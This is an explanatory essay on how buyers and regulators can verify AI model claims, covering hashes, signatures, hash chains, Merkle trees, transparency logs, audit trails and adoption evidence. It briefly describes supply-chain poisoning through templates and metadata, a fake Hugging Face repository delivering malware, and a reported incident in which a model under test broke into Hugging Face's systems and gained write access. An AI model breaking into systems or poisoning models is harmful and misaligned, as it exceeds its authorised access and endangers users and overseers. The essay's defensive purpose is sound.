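# Model registries and tamper-evident provenance records compared with audits, certification and government testing for verifying AI safety and quality

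## What there is to verify about an AI model

Verifying an AI model means checking whether its developer's claims about it are true. This is needed when people who did not build the model have to rely on it, insure it or permit it. For example, a hospital may want software to summarise patient notes, while an insurer covers the hospital's liability and a regulator can take the product off the market. The vendor tells all three that the model is safe and of good quality. None of them watched the training or the tests, so each has to decide how much to believe.

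Some insurers may refuse to take the risk at all. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Joe Lam of the insurance data company Verisk, who helped write the wording, said interest was high but did not know how many insurers were adopting it, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

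Publishing more about a model has limited value. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work. They distinguish verifying, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in a training run, from evaluating, which means measuring or analysing what a model or the company behind it is like. The claim that a model is "safe and good" is too vague to verify until someone breaks it into claims specific enough to be true or false.

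### Weights, systems and tests

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each node in a network of simple calculating units influences the next. During training, a program shows the model examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files, which people can copy, move, alter or mix up.

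The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a first and very expensive stage of training, called pre-training, which produces a "base model", and a later stage that refines it. Fine-tuning belongs to the later stage: a developer trains the model further on additional data, such as a collection of radiology reports, to adapt it to a task. Even a short round of fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different model. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training data, which alters the weights, from users' questions, which do not. A hospital could therefore query a model for a year and still have the same file.

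People use AI models as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The deployment configuration is the full set of choices that determine what a user gets. It includes the weights, the standing instructions that the provider places ahead of every conversation, any documents the system looks up, the filters that block harmful requests, the text-generation settings, and the underlying software and hardware. Changing anything other than the weights can still alter the answers.

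An evaluation is any systematic assessment of how a model or system performs, what it can do, where it is vulnerable or what effects it may have. A benchmark, the most standardised kind, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 patient notes to summarise, each with a list of facts that a good summary must contain. Less standardised evaluations include red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make the system misbehave, and uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

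### Five kinds of claim

Suppose the vendor tells the hospital that its model scored 94 per cent on a benchmark for clinical summaries and is fit for use on the wards. That sentence, with the usual sales material around it, contains claims of five kinds:

- identity: the model that the hospital will run is the one that took the test;
- history: the vendor built it from a named base model and then fine-tuned it on licensed patient records, in that order;
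- execution: somebody ran this test on this model, and the score was 94 per cent;
- validity: the benchmark measures accurate summarising, and not something easier such as copying out the longest sentences;
- adequacy: 94 per cent is good enough for a ward, where the other six per cent may include a drug allergy.

Identity is nearly trivial to verify for a model file on the hospital's own computers, since a short fingerprint computed from the file will show whether it matches another. But most buyers reach a model over the internet by its name, and *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that such a name leads to whatever configuration the provider is running at that moment. In April 2025 users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update that had given too much weight to short-term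 user approval, and reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. The stakes were higher with xAI's Grok. After reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings and a group of American state attorneys general demanded corrective action. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which was meant to fix the problem.

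Less conspicuous changes than these seem to be constant. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names and recorded the code that OpenAI returned each time to identify the configuration behind the answer. Across 69,600 responses, the number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223. The name with 37 was a dated version, of the kind that researchers commonly treat as fixed. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, so a new code is evidence that something in the serving setup differed, but it does not prove that the weights did. Even so, the result is awkward for anyone whose evidence of safety is tied to a model name.

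A claim about history concerns where the model came from. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) defines model provenance as the history of how people built, trained and modified a model, including its architecture, settings, datasets and software environment. For a single training run *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists six things that a developer can put on record:

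- the datasets, their versions and how the developer sampled from them;
- the training code;
- the supporting software;
- the training settings;
- the type of chip;
- the times, logs and output files of the run.

A model's lineage is the chain of parent models and datasets behind it, and developers do not always disclose it to buyers. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer found out within hours by intercepting traffic between Cursor's software and its servers, which contained the model's identifier, though The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot staff with the discovery. Moonshot then confirmed the connection in a statement reposted by the programmer Willison (2026), and described Cursor's access as part of an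 authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now states that the company started with Kimi K2.5, pre-trained it further on data consisting mostly of code, and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good results.

The complaint against Cursor was about disclosure, and Composer 2 may well have been as capable as Cursor advertised. But a model's history still matters to a buyer because it affects licensing and who else's mistakes or intentions the buyer is taking on. It also affects safety. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), drawing on an earlier survey, notes that an attacker who tampers with training data can plant harmful behaviour that standard evaluation does not detect. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public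 Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) sets out questions for judging these summaries, which cover both identity and history, including whether each identifier points to one specific model and whether the provider of a fine-tuned model names the model it came from.

The claim that a model was run and produced a given score is hard to check because it concerns a past event. A folder that holds a model file and a score shows that both exist, but not that the model produced the score. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiments. It marks some historical details as "not verified", records that the exact code behind one set of results was never established, and cautions that a stored file's fingerprint does not necessarily identify what ran at the time. The claim also includes the conditions of the run, since a score of 94 per cent on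 the first attempt is a different result from the best of twenty attempts, and giving the model a search engine changes the test. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

Validity concerns what a test result means. Every step of the hospital's test may have gone exactly as the vendor reports, and the benchmark may still measure the wrong thing. Specialists call this a problem of construct validity. One common cause is contamination, where the test questions were in the training data and the score partly reflects memory. Another is a loosely defined label. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) gives the example of red-teaming, which covers two different exercises. Looking for unforeseen harms calls for a broad mix of testers working freely in realistic conditions. Testing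 whether a particular safeguard holds may call for specialists, perhaps with set definitions and a protocol. A report that "the red team found nothing serious" could be good evidence about the safeguard but almost no evidence about unforeseen harms.

Judging adequacy requires a decision about how good is good enough, which no test supplies. In the hospital example, the model may be adequate if a doctor reads every summary beside the original notes, but inadequate if the summary goes straight to the pharmacy. Bogen recommends that evaluators fix the range of acceptable results before they run the test. This is sound advice, because almost any score can look acceptable to somebody who has already seen it and wants to proceed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release often seems to overstate how useful a system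 is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Part of that gap is a failure of validity, and the rest comes from people treating a sound but narrow measurement as if it settled whether the system is adequate.

### Safety and quality

Safety and quality are different properties, and a model can have one without the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or through malfunction. Quality is how well the model does the job that somebody wants done. A summariser that declined every note mentioning a controlled drug would be cautious but nearly useless, and a model that writes excellent code may also be excellent at writing malware. But the two properties overlap a good deal. Brundage and colleagues count false medical information and faulty code among the harmful failures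 that developers have to prevent, and both are also defects of quality.

A model's safety and quality depend on its use as well as its weights. An invented dosage is harmless in a novel but dangerous in a discharge letter. A nurse on a poisons helpline needs a frank answer about toxic doses, but the same answer might be a serious failure in a chatbot for teenagers, so a refusal rate that counts as safe in one setting is a fault in the other. Success at one job also does not reliably carry over to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current systems as "jagged" because they do very well on some difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. A claim that a model is safe or good is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model's intended use and configuration.

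### Outside examiners and registries

Audits, certification and government testing offer firmer evidence than the vendor's word. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's claims and judges its systems or practices against stated criteria. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. In government testing, a public body runs its own tests on a model, with or without the power to block its release. However, Bogen finds that people use the terms auditing, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and warns that the ambiguity leads them to expect different things from the same exercise.

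The other approach is to keep records, and here the word "registry" causes similar trouble, since it can mean any of three things.

A company's internal model registry catalogues its models and their versions, and typically notes which version is in service. *Who Governs the Machine?* recommends that businesses record the architecture, training data sources, fine-tuning history, other components it depends on, and later modifications for every model they deploy. These records would fit naturally in a registry. The company writes the entries itself, and outsiders do not normally see them.

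A public hosting site, of which Hugging Face is the best known, is a registry in a second sense. Developers upload models for others to download, usually with a "model card" that describes the model's purpose, training data and test results. *AIBoMGen* (2026) points out that without cryptographic checks or outside oversight, model cards remain "self-declared statements". Names on such sites are not necessarily permanent either, a problem that registries of ordinary software have already had. When a small package called left-pad disappeared from the npm registry in 2016, thousands of programs that depended on it, directly or through other packages, could no longer be built.

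The third kind is a government register, a list that a public authority keeps under a law. The AI Act, for example, provides for an EU database of certain high-risk systems. An entry typically names a provider and a product and records what the provider has declared about the product. The authority may never have held a copy of the model.

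## How a tamper-evident model record works

An ordinary registry is a database, and its administrator can change an entry without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident record lets other people detect the change. The administrator can still edit the file, but it will then no longer match the values that other people have kept. Vendors often call such records "immutable", which is too strong. The techniques come from general computer security, and most are decades old.

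### Hashes and signatures

A model file's fingerprint, called a hash, is a fixed-length number that a hash function computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, the most common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one weight out of a trillion gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

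A released model is usually a folder containing the weights, which may fill dozens of files, along with configuration files and a template that arranges a conversation into the format the model takes as input. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation, uses a manifest that lists every file with its hash. Anything missing from the list is unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and metadata that accompany a model, and finds that signing the weights alone does not stop it, but signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs does.

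Hashing a large model need not add much to the time it takes to deliver. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, tested files of up to 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing the files as they downloaded added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, whereas hashing them afterwards added up to 53 per cent.

A hash does not show who made the file. An attacker who replaces a model on a download site can also replace the hash printed beside it, so developers add a digital signature. The developer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. A signing program uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and nobody without that key can produce a valid one. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the hash. A valid signature establishes that the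 holder of the private key signed exactly these files, but not that the model is safe.

Private keys can be lost or stolen. Sigstore, an open-source project, lets developers sign without having to protect a long-term key. The developer logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the account to a temporary key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore combines this login with digital signatures and a public log of identities and signatures. Anyone verifying the model must specify whose signature they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. The buyer relies less on the vendor to protect its keys, and more on the login provider and on the vendor to protect its account.

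### Linking the entries

Hashes and signatures protect single files, but a model's history also has an order. Suppose the hospital's vendor keeps a log with five entries:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Base model | name, version and hash of the files | h₁ |
| 2. Dataset | hash and licence of the patient records | h₂ |
| 3. Fine-tuning run | code, settings and hash of the new weights | h₃ |
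| 4. Evaluation | 94 per cent on the summary benchmark | h₄ |
| 5. Deployment | version released to the hospital, and the approver's name | h₅ |

In a hash chain, each stored hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(entry_i || h_{i−1})

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses an agreed starting value for h₀. It must also write every entry in exactly the same format, because an extra space or a different order of fields would change the hash.

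Suppose somebody at the vendor changes 94 to 97 in the evaluation entry. A checking program recomputes H(entry₄ || h₃), finds that the result differs from the stored h₄, and reports a failure at entry 4. If the editor also replaces h₄, entry 4 passes, but the check fails at entry 5 because the stored h₅ was computed from the old h₄. To pass the check, the editor has to recompute every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log.

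### Proving one entry without showing the rest

Checking a hash chain from the start takes every entry, and the vendor may regard most of them as confidential. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define such a tree for public logs that help website owners notice fraudulent certificates for their sites. They point out that the same mechanism would work for any kind of data. With their rules, the vendor's five entries give this tree:

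```
            R
          /   \
         C     L5
       /   \
      A     B
     / \   / \
    L1 L2 L3 L4
```

L₁ to L₅ are the hashes of the entries. The program then computes A = H(L₁ || L₂), B = H(L₃ || L₄), C = H(A || B) and the root, R = H(C || L₅). In the full definition, the program puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.

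Suppose the hospital has the root R and wants evidence that the evaluation, entry 4, is in the log. The vendor sends the entry with the hashes L₃, A and L₅. The hospital hashes the entry to get L₄, hashes L₄ with L₃ to get B, hashes B with A to get C, and hashes C with L₅ to get a root. If this root equals R, the entry is in the log. The hospital doesn't need to see the other four entries. If someone changes the score from 94 to 97, L₄, B, C and the root all change, so the altered entry no longer leads to R.

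A proof of inclusion like this needs about log₂ n hashes for a log of n entries. That is three hashes for eight entries and 20 for a million. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

### When the operator holds the only copy

All of these checks compare the log with a hash that somebody already trusts. If the vendor holds the only copy of the log and nobody outside has kept an earlier hash, the vendor can change 94 to 97, recompute everything that follows and present a log that passes every test. In the five-entry chain this takes two new hashes, and an ordinary laptop could compute a million in seconds. The vendor's own signatures don't prevent this, because it can sign the new version too. Signatures from other parties help somewhat, because the vendor cannot forge an auditor's signature on a changed entry, but it can still rebuild the log without that entry.

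The remedy is to send hashes outside the company early. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) recommends sending the root at regular intervals to an independent system such as a timestamping service, which signs the root together with the time. The document is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, which has not endorsed it, but the method itself is uncontroversial. Only the root leaves the company, so the entries stay confidential, and a log that someone rewrites in June will not produce the root that the service signed in March. An entry is protected only after a root that covers it has been sent, so with daily timestamps the vendor has up to a day to rewrite a new entry.

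Timestamps also don't prevent the vendor from keeping two logs from the beginning, one with a score of 94 and one with 97, having both roots timestamped, and deciding later which to show to whom. Because the operator of a certificate log can likewise show different clients inconsistent versions, Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a party that clients have to trust.

Consistency proofs and witnesses deal with this. A consistency proof shows that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged. After the evaluation, the vendor's log had four entries and root C. If the hospital kept C, then once the vendor adds the deployment entry, it has to send only L₅, and the hospital checks that H(C || L₅) equals the new root. If the vendor had changed the score in between, it would need to find a replacement for L₅ that, hashed with C, gives the new root, which is as hard as breaking the hash function.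 For a larger log with n entries, Laurie and colleagues put the maximum proof length at log₂ n, rounded up, plus one.

A witness is an independent organisation that does this check for everybody. It keeps the last root it saw from a log and countersigns a new one only after receiving a valid consistency proof. Suppose there are five witnesses and buyers accept only roots with at least three countersignatures. Any two groups of three out of five have a member in common, so two conflicting versions of a log could both get enough countersignatures only if at least one witness broke the rules. A public, append-only log with protections of this kind is called a transparency log.

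Witnesses do not normally read the entries, so someone else must. In Certificate Transparency, a website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Similarly, a base model's developer might search a model log for unauthorized releases signed in its name. None of these mechanisms can detect an entry that was false when the vendor wrote it.

### Logging decisions beside technical events

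A log of hashes and scores doesn't show who approved a model's release, on what evidence and with what restrictions. Investigators want to know this after a harmful error. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that records these decisions along with the hashes and scores.

In one of their hypothetical cases, doctors use a tool called NoteAssist to draft visit summaries. Months after its introduction, a patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, often where a doctor had used the tool. The office needs to know which version was running, which prompt templates it used, how often doctors accepted drafts with few edits, and who approved its expansion beyond the first group of users. In many organisations, this information is scattered across vendor documents, configuration tools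 and email threads.

The design has three layers, which Ojewale and colleagues call capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the training, deployment and monitoring tools record relevant events, such as the start of a fine-tuning run or a change to the prompt template. People enter other events themselves. They approve a dataset or a release, grant a waiver that permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose, or attest, for example, that the evaluation was complete or that the data had the right licences. Each of these entries names the person responsible and gives the reasons, the scope and the supporting documents.

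The store layer puts all events into one hash chain. Every event has the same format, with a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. In the use layer, an auditor checks the chain and then searches it by those identifiers. Approvals, evaluations and deployments all carry a model identifier, so the auditor can see whether the approved version was the one deployed and whether it was approved before or after deployment. An industry could add rules on top of the format, such as requiring an approval before any high-risk deployment.

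If a second company in the supply chain refuses to share its raw log, the design lets it publish a signed pointer to an event with a few harmless fields, such as a version number and a hash. An auditor can then confirm the connection without seeing the rest of the log.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python. Adding it to a typical training script takes a few lines, and managers can enter approvals through a separate command-line tool without editing the code. A verification function replays the chain and reports where the first mismatch occurs.

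Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The trail shows the order of events, but not whether one caused another. In the NoteAssist case, someone would still have to review the patients' charts. A busy system can produce millions of events, more than anyone can read without good filtering tools. The logs may contain personal data or be used to monitor employees, and the approach moves the work of accountability from outside watchdogs to developers. They also leave to future research how auditors and regulators would use such a trail, and whether having one changes anybody's behaviour.

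They write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, which is too strong a claim for the simplest version of the design. If the vendor deletes the last two entries of a five-entry chain, the remaining three still form a valid chain, and an auditor can detect the deletion only with a later hash kept outside the log. The full design allows for outside timestamps and transparency services, but the Python version relies on the hash chain alone. It therefore protects against careless or junior editors much better than against the company that runs it.

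### The kinds of record in use

Several existing tools use some of these techniques, and they differ mainly in what they cover and whom a buyer still has to trust.

| Record | What it covers | Whom a buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Internal registry, such as MLflow | versions, settings and scores | the company's administrators |
| Model signature | the files of one release | the signer |
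| Build attestation | how a process turned inputs into a file | the operator of the build service |
| AI bill of materials | component models, datasets and software | the author of the list |
| Blockchain anchor | the root of a log kept elsewhere | the author of each entry |

MLflow is an open-source registry that also logs the settings and results of training runs. Engineers can use it to repeat an experiment or return to an earlier model. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) counts it among the systems that record detailed histories without giving outsiders a way to verify them. A company could add a way to verify them by sending hashes of its registry entries to a transparency log.

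Model signatures are the simplest of these records for outsiders to check, but they stop being useful when somebody converts the model. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of 16. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the developer's signature does not cover this file, which usually comes from somebody else. The converter can sign it, but a dishonest converter could just as easily sign a sabotaged file. To confirm that the quantised file derives from the signed original, a third party has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This requires a record of the exact tool, settings and calibration data, and of how the tool was compiled, because small differences in rounding between computers change the result.

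Build attestations are meant to hold this kind of information. In-toto, a widely used format, ties the hash of an output file to a signed statement about how the file was produced. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines levels of trust in that statement. Level 1 requires only a description of the build. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the description, and level 3 also requires the service to keep the signing keys out of reach of the people whose software it builds.

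The Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers download most Python software, accepts such attestations. They link an uploaded file to the source repository, the automated workflow and the exact version of the code that produced it (PyPI, 2024). After attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular AI library, responders could trace the malicious activity because the project used attestations, according to Martin-Jones in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. The attestations did not prevent the attack, since a build service will sign an accurate statement about a sabotaged build.

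Training is harder to attest than an ordinary software build because few can afford to repeat the training of a large model, while almost anyone can rebuild a small software package to check it. If the developer also runs the computers used for training, the attestation is still only the developer's own claim, in a more convenient format.

An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, much as a software bill of materials lists the libraries in a program. CycloneDX, a common format for software bills of materials, has a version for machine learning. The list is most useful after something goes wrong. If a dataset turns out to contain planted examples, a company with good lists can find every model that used it within minutes. A signature on the list identifies its author, but the list may still be incomplete.

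Most of these records are designed for a single author, but a deployed model may combine one company's base model with another's adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that single signatures cannot represent such combinations, and calls for compound signatures that verify the base model and the adaptation while keeping the link between them.

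### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a log that many computers copy and extend under common rules. Each block contains the hash of the one before. Chen and colleagues' system, FG-Trac, records what happens to each training example and uses a blockchain, which they compare to a public notary. The detailed log stays on the developer's storage and grows with the number of events. At intervals, FG-Trac combines new events into a Merkle tree and writes only the root to the blockchain. The root is the same small size whether the tree has ten entries or ten million.

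A witnessed log offers much of the same protection as a large public blockchain. But with a blockchain, nobody has to choose the witnesses, and the roots remain available even if the log's operator and every witness go out of business. This could matter to rival companies in different countries that cannot agree on any organisation to trust. A vendor can still keep two logs, write roots for both to the blockchain under different accounts, and later reveal only one, unless buyers know in advance which account to watch and demand consistency proofs between its roots.

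In return, the vendor pays a fee for each transaction, waits for confirmation and maintains more software. Publication is also permanent, which conflicts with legal rights to have personal data deleted. For append-only logs in general, Kamimura suggests logging only hashes of sensitive data, or encrypting the data and destroying the key when somebody asks for deletion. But a hashed patient number is not anonymous, because anyone can hash every possible patient number and compare the results. FG-Trac's prototype identifies people in its logs by this kind of hash.

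Some companies prefer a private blockchain that only a few approved members run. This gives up the main advantage of a public blockchain, because outsiders have to trust a short list of named organisations, as they would with witnesses. A witnessed log is probably the better choice for most model developers.

### Adoption

Developers have started signing models faster than users have started checking the signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the OpenSSF signing tool in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has integrated the specification. *Signing in Four Public Software Package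 Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face supported signed changes to a repository but had no stated policy on signing.

Kliukovkin found in 2026 that recipients still had to check a model's signatures manually as it downloaded. KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of computers, typically downloads the model after the cluster's security checks have finished, so those checks don't cover the model's files. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe verify hashes and signatures during the download, and the project was still reviewing the idea.

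Records of model conversions are worse. In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded the full conversion environment, and only 19 named the release of the conversion software. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the four-bit files they tested. After they worked out two missing details, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on a common type of processor. So most of these files were what their publishers said they were, but a buyer could not have confirmed this from the record.

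Signed build records are more common for ordinary software than for AI models, but they are still the exception. PyPI (2025) reports that 17 per cent of uploads over the year carried an attestation, and that more than 50,000 projects used "trusted publishing", which lets an automated service upload releases without a long-lived password.

Public logs have become cheaper to run. In October 2025 Sigstore released a new version of Rekor, its transparency log, which stores entries as static files. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* said built-in witnessing would follow soon, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now lists it among the log's features. Rekor no longer stores attestations, and it returns a proof of inclusion only when someone uploads an entry, so users have to keep both themselves.

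Speed is unlikely to hold back adoption. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) signed and logged the requests that language models send to outside tools, in tests with up to 50,000 requests. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. However, their security analysis excludes compromised verification servers and insiders, and a buyer may worry most about a company's own staff.

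There is much less evidence about whether these records help in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit logs, provenance records and similar mechanisms. Many proposed an architecture or built a prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic production, over a long period or within an organisation's actual approval process.

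## False, missing and mismatched entries

Hashes, signatures and logs detect changes made after somebody records a file or an event. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI model "very weird and unprecedented"* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the intruding agents obtained write permissions. Detecting changes mattered because an altered model on such a popular site could have spread widely. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and described its software packages as "verified clean". The claim about packages is stronger because it implies a completed check, while the claim about models means only that investigators had found nothing.

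Hugging Face did not explain how it checked the models, so it is unclear how much hashes or signatures contributed to the finding, though they could have helped a good deal. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains that models on the site are Git repositories, and Git identifies each version by a hash. Anyone who had kept a hash from before July, or a developer's signature over the files, could check the copy on the site against it without relying on Hugging Face. Hashes stored only on the company's own servers would be weaker evidence, since the intruder might have replaced them too.

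Even a perfect match between a model and its record would show only that the model has not changed since it was uploaded. An intact record can still mislead, because an entry may be false from the start or missing, the publisher may be an impostor, or the record may describe something other than what is running.

### Entries that were false when written

A hash chain preserves whatever somebody puts into it, so if the hospital's vendor measures 91 per cent and logs 94, the chain protects the false figure. Hugging Face's catalogue contains a harmless example of false entries. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on the site. Every model from before 2 March 2022 has that day as its creation date, because the site began tracking dates then and filled in the older ones. These dates therefore can't be used to work out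 which of two early models came first.

People can also log false information without knowing it. Many researchers use models through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to a model on someone else's computers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell them. They found that 187 research papers had used these services, 116 of which had passed peer review.

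A researcher's software typically logs the name of the model it requested but cannot verify which model responded. If the reseller substitutes a cheaper model, a tamper-evident log of the experiment will preserve the wrong name with a valid timestamp. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the experiments in the 187 papers, so nobody knows how many of them name the wrong model.

Tamper-evidence helps a little here, because the author of a false entry cannot quietly correct it later. If the hospital later obtains the raw test output and finds 91, the signed entry shows who reported 94 and when. A vendor that expects someone to check the raw output therefore has a reason to be careful. A second signature from someone who watched the test would be better evidence, but the hospital would have to trust that witness.

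### Entries that nobody made

A proof of inclusion cannot show that a log is complete. For example, a vendor can run a benchmark twenty times, log only the best run, and still have a valid chain.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that ran Meta's open Llama models for paying customers. Only two disclosed a technique that could change the models' output. Together.ai said it quantised models, and Fireworks AI said it reused stored answers for similar requests. But 11 of the 31 services tested answered differently from Meta's published weights, and ten of those 11 belonged to companies that had disclosed no such technique. Some of the differences may have been bugs rather than deliberate savings, but in either case customers had no entry to question.

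Many models have little or no record. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for only 67 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. Half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

Finding a missing entry requires comparing the log with a count that the vendor does not control. Sequence numbers are the simplest count, but they do not reveal gaps if the vendor assigns them, because the vendor can give a skipped entry's number to the next entry. The owner of a benchmark could instead issue a numbered permit for every run and expect a result for each number.

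Invoices can serve the same purpose. If one run of the hospital's benchmark costs $30 in computing time and the cloud provider billed the vendor $600, the log should contain about twenty runs. For training, an auditor could count chip-hours. A thousand chips rented for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours, so if the logged runs account for 500,000, the vendor would need to explain the other 220,000.

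A gap between the records and an outside count of computing time may have an innocent explanation, because failed runs and unrelated projects use computing time and chips sometimes stand idle. If a company owns its chips, there is no rental invoice, so the auditor has to rely on electricity bills or the company's own usage records. Outside counts are therefore better at detecting that something is missing than at identifying it.

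### Publishers who are not who they seem

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within weeks an unaffiliated repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face. Its model card copied the original almost exactly and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. HiddenLayer, a security company, discovered the fake on 7 May. It reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) that, unlike the original, the fake's instructions told users to run a file that, on Windows, installed software for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

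The repository topped the site's list of trending models, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

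Integrity checks would not have caught the malicious program, because the files were exactly those the publisher had uploaded. The publisher could also have signed them and put the signature in a transparency log. One function in the program had a name suggesting that it verified a checksum, a value used to detect changed files, but it turned off a security check on internet connections and fetched the attacker's commands.

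A user has to know whose signature to expect, so someone who wanted OpenAI's model would have had to get the correct account name or key from a source other than the repository, such as OpenAI's website. This takes a minute, but many people probably skip it when a page looks familiar and seems to have 244,000 downloads. A company can make the decision for its employees by keeping a list of approved publishers and blocking all others, though it would still have to trust whoever maintains the list.

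### Unrecorded files and settings

Sometimes the record covers the right weights but omits other things that shape the model's answers. The tokenizer file, for example, determines how software splits text into tokens, the numbered units a language model processes. If somebody swaps this file, the same weights receive different numbers for the same sentence. The conversation template and the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions, are also separate from the weights.

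*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attack through templates and metadata that changed the answers users received from fifteen language and vision-language models. The attack needed both a settings file and a wrapper, a script that prepares prompts and processes the model's answers, so someone inspecting only one of them could miss it.

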